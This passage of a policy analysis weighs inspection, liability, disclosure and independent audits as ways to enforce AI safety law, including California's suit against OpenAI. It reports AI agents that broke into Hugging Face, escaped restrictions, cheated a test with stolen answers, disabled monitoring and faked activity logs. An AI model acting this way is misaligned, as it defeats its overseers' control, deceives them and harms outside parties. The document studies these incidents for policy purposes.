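tests, and none at all if L is below k/v. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, for example, she stops looking once L falls to 0.05. If L is 0.5, she runs 4.6 tests on average and catches the company 90% of the time. If L is 2, she runs only 1.8 tests and catches it 97.5% of the time, because careless deletion is easy to spot.

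Lin and colleagues call the result a paradox. As more people ask for deletion, thorough deletion damages the model more, so the company gets more careless. Yet if fines and the number of requests are both high, the auditor can respond by testing less.

Higher fines do improve deletion in this game, partly because the auditor counts the fine as income, which breaks the first of the two assumptions behind Tsebelis's result. But the improvement levels off quickly, and in the simulations most of it came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test. Lin and colleagues calibrated the game on a model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, so the levelling off is more informative than the exact fine at which it happened.

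They also compare secret audits with audits where the auditor announces the number of tests beforehand. Announcing always makes the auditor better off, as the theory of commitment suggests, but it doesn't always improve deletion. The public benefits only if the auditor has the right goals. An auditor who cares mainly about income from fines minus costs will commit to fewer tests, and the company then deletes less thoroughly.

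### What the law allows

Becker's approach can work only if real penalties are large enough. If d × v is less than c, inspectors would have to examine more than 100% of models to deter the violation, so no inspection rate is sufficient.

The table applies three maximum penalties to a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion, treating a euro as a dollar. The middle columns assume that inspectors examine every model. The last column gives the inspection rate needed to deter a violation that saves the developer $10 million, if inspections find the violation half the time.

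| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest saving it can deter if inspections always succeed | If they succeed one time in ten | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €600 million | €600 million | €60 million | 3.3% |
| California Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | $2,500 | $250 | Impossible |

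SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets penalties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is less than a company at the revenue threshold takes in on an average day. The limit covers failing to publish a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the limit is the same for repeat offenders.

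A $1 million penalty may be enough to deter a developer from failing to publish a required document. Writing the document probably costs less than that, and anyone can see for free that it isn't on the company's website. Skipping the safety work that the document describes could save far more and is much harder to detect. Even if it were certain to be caught, a developer that saved $10 million this way would be deterred only if it expected at least ten proven violations.

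California considered larger penalties than those in SB 53. Amendments to the bill reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with an earlier bill that would have set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, those limits would be $50 million and $150 million. The earlier bill would also have required annual independent audits, while SB 53 has no schedule of inspections.

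*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The percentage cap applies to the whole company's turnover, so it is especially heavy for a firm that earns most of its money outside AI.

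Even this limit is too low if safety is expensive enough. If safe work costs 12.5% of revenue, as in the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a developer with no other business saves that share of its turnover by skipping it and risks a fine of 3%. The 12.5% is an assumption, but when inspections miss half of violations, a 3% fine can't deter a violation that saves more than 1.5% of turnover.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct. The law limits the civil penalty to $2,500 per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants that sum for every proven violation by each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 alleged incidents once against each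 defendant, but it could reach $5 billion if the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers. A developer therefore can't work out its expected penalty without guessing how a court will count violations.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. This cannot deter anyone on its own unless detection is certain, because a developer would risk losing only what it gained from the violation and might keep it all. Court orders may matter more, since an order to change how a company tests its models could set it back months. The fine for ignoring such an order is modest. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) gives a maximum of $6,000 for each intentional violation, with each day of continuing conduct counted separately. That comes to about $2.2 million a year, although courts have other ways to enforce their orders.

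All of these figures are maximums. Lin and colleagues report that only 1.3% of investigations by European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to fines, and that many of those fines were later reduced. If every investigation had concerned a real violation, a fine would have had to be about 77 times what the company saved by the violation to deter the company. Some of the companies were presumably innocent, so the true multiple is lower, but a large maximum fine doesn't guarantee a large expected penalty.

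### Companies that make themselves harder to inspect

A legislature could respond by raising the maximum fine, but a bigger fine also gives a developer more reason to hide violations. If the fine rises tenfold and the developer responds by hiding its violations well enough to cut the chance of detection from 50% to 5%, the expected penalty stays the same. Lambin and Raizonville cite a 1990 paper by Malik which found that, for this reason, the highest possible penalty may not be the best one.

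Lambin and Raizonville's own model is about algorithms that are hard to explain. Making an algorithm easier to understand helps a firm find and fix its own faults, but it can also help a regulator find them. If it helps the regulator enough, the firm may deliberately make the algorithm harder to understand. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make this worse, because the regulator may then concentrate its audits on the clearest algorithms, where it is most likely to find faults. They conclude that in such cases governments should consider setting a minimum standard of explainability or doing without audits.

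An AI developer has similar choices about which logs to keep and whether staff put their worries in writing. To deter concealment, SB 53 penalises false statements, and Article 101 of the AI Act penalises misleading information and refusal to give the Commission access to a model. But in each law the maximum penalty for hiding a violation is the same as for the violation itself. Unless the authorities punish the two separately, a developer that already faces the maximum has little to lose by obstructing them.

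### Liability in place of inspection

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes, whether or not the developer was careless. Nobody has to inspect the system beforehand. The developer, which knows the most about its own product, decides how much safety work is worth doing to avoid paying damages.

The economist Roland Fryer proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that AI companies should choose between liability and inspection. A company could either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or disclose nothing and accept strict liability, with penalties set at the full cost of the harm to society. Fryer expects safe companies to choose the auditor and risky ones to choose liability, so each company's choice would reveal a level of risk that the regulator could not observe directly.

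Whether this scheme works depends on how often the auditor detects danger. Suppose a safe company expects to cause $5 million of harm a year, a risky one expects to cause $100 million, and an audit costs either of them $2 million. The safe company prefers the audit to liability. The risky company does too, unless its expected penalty from the audit exceeds $98 million. The penalty must therefore exceed $196 million if the auditor detects the danger half the time, and $980 million if she detects it one time in ten. The scheme saves the cost of auditing companies that choose liability, but it still needs thorough audits and very large penalties for the rest. It also assumes that companies know how risky they are, which a new company may not.

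A more basic objection to liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. For example, safety work that costs $50 million might cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which is worth $100 million to society. A company with $3 billion in assets can lose at most $3 billion, so the work is worth only $30 million to the company. That is less than the work costs, so the company will skip it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and a disaster could be far larger.

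Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer that might owe billions would want to inspect the company first, so somebody would still be paying for checks. Fines for unsafe conduct avoid much of the problem because they don't have to match the harm. If unsafe conduct saves $50 million and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it, which this company could pay. That favours Becker's approach over pure liability, provided that inspections continue.

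Liability also does nothing about harm that nobody can trace. If someone builds a weapon with a chatbot's help, investigators may never learn that he used one, let alone which. A chatbot that gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice might cause many deaths without giving any family reason to sue. If victims can trace one case in twenty, damages must be twenty times the harm to give the developer the right incentive, and damages that large are more likely to exceed what the developer can pay.

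The law can make it even harder to trace harm to a model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if it is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. These limits are reasonable, but they give a developer grounds to dispute its responsibility after a disaster, when the best evidence may be in its own logs. An inspector who tests the model before release only needs to find the fault, without connecting it to any victim.

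## The view that developers should publish so that others can check

Developers already hold most of the evidence about how their AI systems behave. Outsiders who want the same evidence have to gather it themselves, and each newcomer repeats the work. Supporters of disclosure want developers to publish what they know once, so that everyone can use it.

Publishing could save a lot of money. Suppose 200 customers, newspapers and government agencies would each have to spend $50,000 to learn how well a model's weapons safeguards work, for a total of $10 million. If the developer can write up its own results for $500,000 and each of the 200 spends $1,000 reading them, the total is $700,000.

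Publishing a false claim also exposes a developer to legal action. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen notes that, for the largest developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. A reader who can't test a claim can still give it some weight, because lying carries legal risk.

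Silence can be informative too, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. Suppose five developers had 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 safety incidents last year, and customers know these numbers but not which developer had which. At first, they assume a silent developer had the average number, 40. The developers with 0 and 20 publish to look better. The average among the silent ones is now 60, so the developer with 40 publishes, followed by the one with 60. Customers can then work out that the last silent developer had 80.

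This works only if a published number has to be true and complete. Otherwise, a developer with 80 incidents could publish 27 as the full list and look better than the developers with 40 and 60.

Disclosure may also help governments write better laws later. Lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public unprotected, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to SB 53. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and others, 2025). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law because it avoids rigid technical requirements and government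 approval of new models, while Ziosi and her co-writers consider the law only a first step.

### What developers must publish or file

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act is a similar state law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

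| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model | Safety framework, much as in California | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
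| Filed with government | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models; incident reports | Incident reports, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Full safety framework; a full report on each model before release; incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

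The summaries of internal use matter because a developer's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released. Developers must send these summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, but the statute, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lets them choose another "reasonable schedule" if they inform the state. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

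SB 53 leaves most of the reading and checking to the public. It therefore rests on the assumptions that publishing is a small burden on the developer, outsiders can verify what they read, somebody will read it, and omissions will come to light. To help expose omissions, the law protects whistleblowers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when the governor signed it. The RAISE Act rests on the same assumptions and two more: that a developer can file a useful incident report within three days, and that the new office can act on what it receives.

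The EU code depends less on the public. The European Commission's AI Office gets the full reports and does the work of reading them, so the code depends on the office having enough expert staff to notice when a report is wrong or incomplete.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a developer builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A developer gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

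The third edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies, which scored 40 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average was about 35. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The average had been 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The drop to 40 may exaggerate the decline, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The earlier rise is more revealing, because developers disclosed information for the 2024 edition that they had never published before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They already had this information and released it when academics asked, so the cost of publishing is unlikely to have been what stopped them.

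The length of safety reports varies just as widely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has 120 pages, nearly three times as many as its predecessor. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages and came out some weeks after people could first use the model. At three minutes a page, the longer document takes six hours to read and the shorter one 18 minutes. A six-page report probably leaves out a great deal, but readers can more easily overlook an awkward result in a 120-page one.

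### Faults the developer hasn't found

Disclosure is cheap only for facts that the developer already has, and a developer with gaps in its monitoring has to pay for its own checks before it has anything to publish. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a later review in which OpenAI found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites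 of two federal agencies.

A duty to publish can make those checks less attractive to developers. In a hypothetical example, better monitoring costs $1 million a year and reveals 50 incidents, each of which costs the developer $200,000 in lost business and legal fees once it is public. Monitoring then costs $11 million in total, which the developer can avoid by not monitoring, since it would have no incidents to report.

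In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by assessing less. SB 53 comes close to this, since its regular filing summarizes "any assessment" of the risks of internal use, and the developer's own framework determines how thorough the assessment is.

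Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements, and would allow companies to combine and anonymise their reports so that a company isn't punished for finding its own faults. But anonymity also limits who can use the reports. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, and the California Legislature has told it to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Lawmakers can learn from these summaries, but customers can't use them to decide which developer to leave. In Bashir and colleagues' game, the prospect of losing customers makes user checks effective.

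### Testing a published claim

Developers can also avoid legal exposure by being vague. SB 53 only requires them to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. It doesn't prescribe a standard for the disclosures, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill. If a developer promises to ask every new model 5,000 questions about weapons and asks 3,000, an investigator with access to its records can prove that it broke the promise. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break. The threat of legal action is supposed to make published statements reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

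Outsiders who test a specific claim may break the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Testing the safeguards requires such attempts. The user who made twelve requests for help with weapons could lose her account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce stills from well-known films.

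Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such rules discourage good-faith research. They asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. Such a promise would place little burden on a developer and make its published claims easier to check. SB 53 doesn't require one, so it gives outsiders documents to read but no right to test the systems described in them.

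### Incidents that nobody had to report

SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words. Arnold and Llerena compared the definition with what was known about the Hugging Face break-in in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

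The first condition was arguable. The agents had escaped their restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen answers, but one could say they had simply used every available means to solve the task. The second was probably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

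California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. About two weeks later, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding strengthens the case that there was deception, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection that officials often can't tell whether an incident is reportable without the information a report is supposed to give them. Even if a report had been mandatory, it would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary.

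The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline and no condition about deception. This category fits the break-in better, though it is less clear whether it covers an internal test of an unreleased model.

The public learned of this incident because the victim noticed. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. When an incident has no outside victim, or the victim never finds out, it may become public only if the developer or an employee reveals it.

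### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit gives a rare estimate of how much a developer had left unpublished. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. The total was also higher than the number outside researchers had found, according to NPR.

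No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, or one public disclosure may have covered several. The gap between 80 and 27 is therefore weak evidence of how much danger OpenAI kept quiet about. If the figures are accurate, though, the gap is strong evidence that outsiders could not have worked out the total from what OpenAI had published.

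OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the break-in the company had made an extensive effort to be transparent, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards. He also said it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI does not dispute either figure in the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press. According to Reuters, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents on September 16, and promised in it to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state's figures suggest that two months later OpenAI was still far from keeping that promise.

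To learn even this much, the state had to use legal powers that customers and journalists don't have. A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded information from OpenAI by letter (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Mission Local reports that members of Congress had also asked for key records, with little success. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

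The subpoena didn't produce everything the state wanted. The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. The state also says OpenAI left its detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On the state's account, it got a count of the incidents but not enough detail to judge how serious they were. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, it would have closed off one of the few easy ways to discover omissions. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe whistleblower protections as a key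 instrument for increasing transparency.

The suit makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another under public nuisance law, and neither is brought under SB 53. The first supports part of the case for disclosure, because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work, and it could not have alleged this if the company had never discussed safety. But NPR notes that the complaint also draws on incidents OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

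A duty that applied equally to every developer would reduce that disadvantage. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. That would help developers find incidents they now miss, but the state would still need a subpoena to learn about them unless the law also required developers to report them.

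## The view that only deep independent audits are worth having

California says it needed a subpoena to get even a count of OpenAI's incidents. Supporters of deep audits want an independent auditor to read such records before anything goes wrong, keep the developer's secrets, and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

Companies already accept this in other parts of their business. Accountants read their books, and before a merger the buyer's advisers may study trade secrets in a "clean room", an isolated space for handling sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI, in which auditors would work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops and face legal penalties for leaks. OpenMined's PySyft software may eventually let an auditor test a model while both sides keep their material hidden from each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute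 have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The price looks low next to what the largest developers spend. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a light audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would take about 0.03% of the annual AI budget of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. It would come to $5,000 each if divided among the 200 customers, newspapers and agencies in the earlier example, a tenth of the price of their own checks. The developer would also bear the cost of its staff's time and any delay to a release, which could easily exceed the auditor's fee.

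Without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less. Customers can't tell the two apart, so the careful developer gets no reward for the extra expense. Audits could let the careful developer prove the difference. Underwriters Laboratories has long provided this kind of proof for makers of consumer products who pay for certification.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would get more work if audits became standard, so the paper isn't a neutral estimate of how much auditing the industry needs. Brundage and colleagues make a milder claim than Apollo does. They call tests of public products valuable but insufficient, and they would accept a light audit as the minimum for the industry.

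### How an accurate audit can mislead

An abstraction error can start with a small change to a product. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March and finds that it refuses to help with weapons. In April the developer connects it to a search engine and relaxes a filter that frustrated chemistry students. The model hasn't changed, but the auditor's finding no longer describes the product.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation might still complete the task inside an agent, a program that breaks a job into many steps and gives the model tools to carry them out. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may be safe behind strong controls, and an auditor who tested the model without them would judge the developer too harshly.

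Brundage and colleagues say that examining the whole company includes looking at models the public never sees, the computing hardware, and how managers decide what to release. They note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two leading developers, which no test of a public chatbot would have revealed.

Deep audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, and again after a major release or incident, while running automated tests of the product continuously. The expensive audit therefore depends on cheap checks to show when its conclusions are out of date.

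### Four levels of assurance

The proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much an auditor has to trust what the company says. A company's claim that its model refuses to help people make weapons illustrates what each level adds.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and a limited set of internal documents. A good report means that standard methods turned up no glaring problem in that time. The auditor might miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and would probably miss anything the company hid. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

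At AAL-2, the auditor can remove every safeguard, read samples of the training and testing logs, and see the unredacted safety case, the company's structured argument that its system is safe. She also studies release checklists and asks staff in several departments whether people follow them. A reader of a good report may conclude that the company ran the tests it described, didn't pick only the flattering results, and followed its own procedure for that release. But she sees only samples, so a second model without the safeguards could exist in a part of the company she didn't visit.

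AAL-3 is designed to find that second model. The auditor can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, and follow major decisions as the company makes them. She also compares the company's computing power with the work it reports, which is called compute accounting. In an invented example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours, but the company's records account for only 140 million. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 76 million chip-hours are enough to train a model above the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 applies. Readers could conclude from a favorable AAL-3 report that no such gap exists, but they could be wrong if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or if several parties had colluded.

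At AAL-4, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several audit teams work independently, inspectors arrive without notice, and technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting secret computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and suggest that the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

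| Level | Length | Rough price | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

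Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and they recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. Neither level can rule out deliberate deception, which is what a developer with something to hide would try in the inspection game. The audits available soonest are therefore better at catching carelessness than fraud.

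### Audits in law

The most detailed American proposal is in a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has two tiers of audit. Very large developers would have to meet the requirements of both.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
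| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Standard | The developer's own published safety framework | Whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
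| Payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires the organisation, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
| Assumption about supply | Competent auditors exist within a year of enactment | The duty begins up to a year after Commerce first licenses an organisation with room for a client |

The bill doesn't set or cap auditors' fees, so it relies on developers of this size being able to pay whatever the market charges. A developer that denied its auditor access could be fined up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. The total could reach $365 million after a year, whereas SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million.

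In the lower tier, a company writes the standard that its auditor applies, so a company that promises little could pass easily. To prevent this, the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The upper tier's standard is hard to apply. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. On a simple reading, a model expected to produce $50 billion of benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Two competent auditors could also disagree widely about either number. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, told a panel in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define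 what an audit measures. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His members have an interest in lighter rules, but his criticism does apply to this definition.

After a bad assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will respond, and the auditor then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The assessment doesn't lead directly to a fine. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The consequences of less urgent faults depend largely on whether the department's future regulations make corrections compulsory.

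Illinois's SB 315 also calls for audits. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would regulate the auditors themselves. Anyone performing an AI audit required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about misconduct. The bill wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor, so the demand for audits would have to come from other laws. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, originally proposed a voluntary scheme. The Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify developers against those bodies' own plans for reducing risk, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The scheme depends on developers valuing that protection more than the cost of certification.

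The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. Six technology companies signed it, but it has no legal force, so an auditor appointed under it would have only the access that the company chose to give.

Congress hasn't voted on the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It was referred to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit requirements. On November 19, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

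The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

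### A shortage of auditors

One objection to compulsory audits is that hardly anyone can do them. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, but they argue that the existing field of evaluators could grow if developers, insurers and governments created steady demand. To keep standards up, they propose accrediting auditors and setting up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

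That model can fail when an audit firm depends on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose fraud its auditors failed to stop, as an example. There are only a few frontier developers, so AI auditors would have the same problem from the start.

Licensing improves quality but makes the shortage worse. The FRONTIER Act would require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but many people with the right skills have worked in it or need its cooperation for their research. An organisation could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it hadn't warned the developer.

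To make the work less risky, the bill would shield licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The shield would probably draw more firms into the market. But Brundage and colleagues list liability among the pressures that keep auditors rigorous, so it may also lower the quality of audits somewhat.

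A few licensed firms could then become a bottleneck. The deadline to hire an auditor starts running for every very large developer once a single licensed organisation has room for one client. If seven developers each needed ten auditors all year, and the licensed firms employed 40 qualified people between them, three developers would have no auditors. A newcomer that had just crossed the threshold would have 90 days to find an auditor, while its established rivals might have booked all 40 for years. If the newcomer took another 90 days to hire one, its fines could reach $90 million. The bill orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and the barriers to entry, but an annual report wouldn't help a company that needed an auditor immediately.

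The size thresholds are supposed to keep new developers out of this queue. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares startups. The figures mostly support his claim. A new company that spends $200 million a year on AI for three years has spent $600 million, so it would need neither kind of audit. A company that just reaches the lower threshold spends about $333 million a year, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.3% of that. Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

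These thresholds address the objection about startups well, but they work less well for a company that has recently become very large and still has to compete with older rivals for scarce auditors. A waiver for any developer that could show every licensed organisation had turned it away would help, but it would leave a very capable model unexamined for a while.

The thresholds also exempt some dangerous developers. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to be covered, so a laboratory that spent $8 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from both audits. The bill applies to internal use because an unreleased model can cause harm, but a company that never releases anything could fall outside it. Lieu's separate AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown of powerful systems, has a similar gap because it covers only systems that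 cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

Brundage and colleagues would define frontier AI by what a system can do. Their definition would cover a laboratory with no sales and a company that found a cheap way to train a powerful model. But somebody would have to test a model to learn whether it needed an audit, whereas a company's revenue and spending are already in its accounts.

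### Government examiners

If qualified private auditors are scarce and depend on the companies they examine, governments could do the audits themselves. Stein and colleagues give the most systematic account of when governments should. They studied nine cases, ranging from aircraft and medical software to company accounts and large online platforms. For each case, they recorded who wrote the methods, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They also rated each industry as high, medium or low on seven factors, using a rough measure for each factor.

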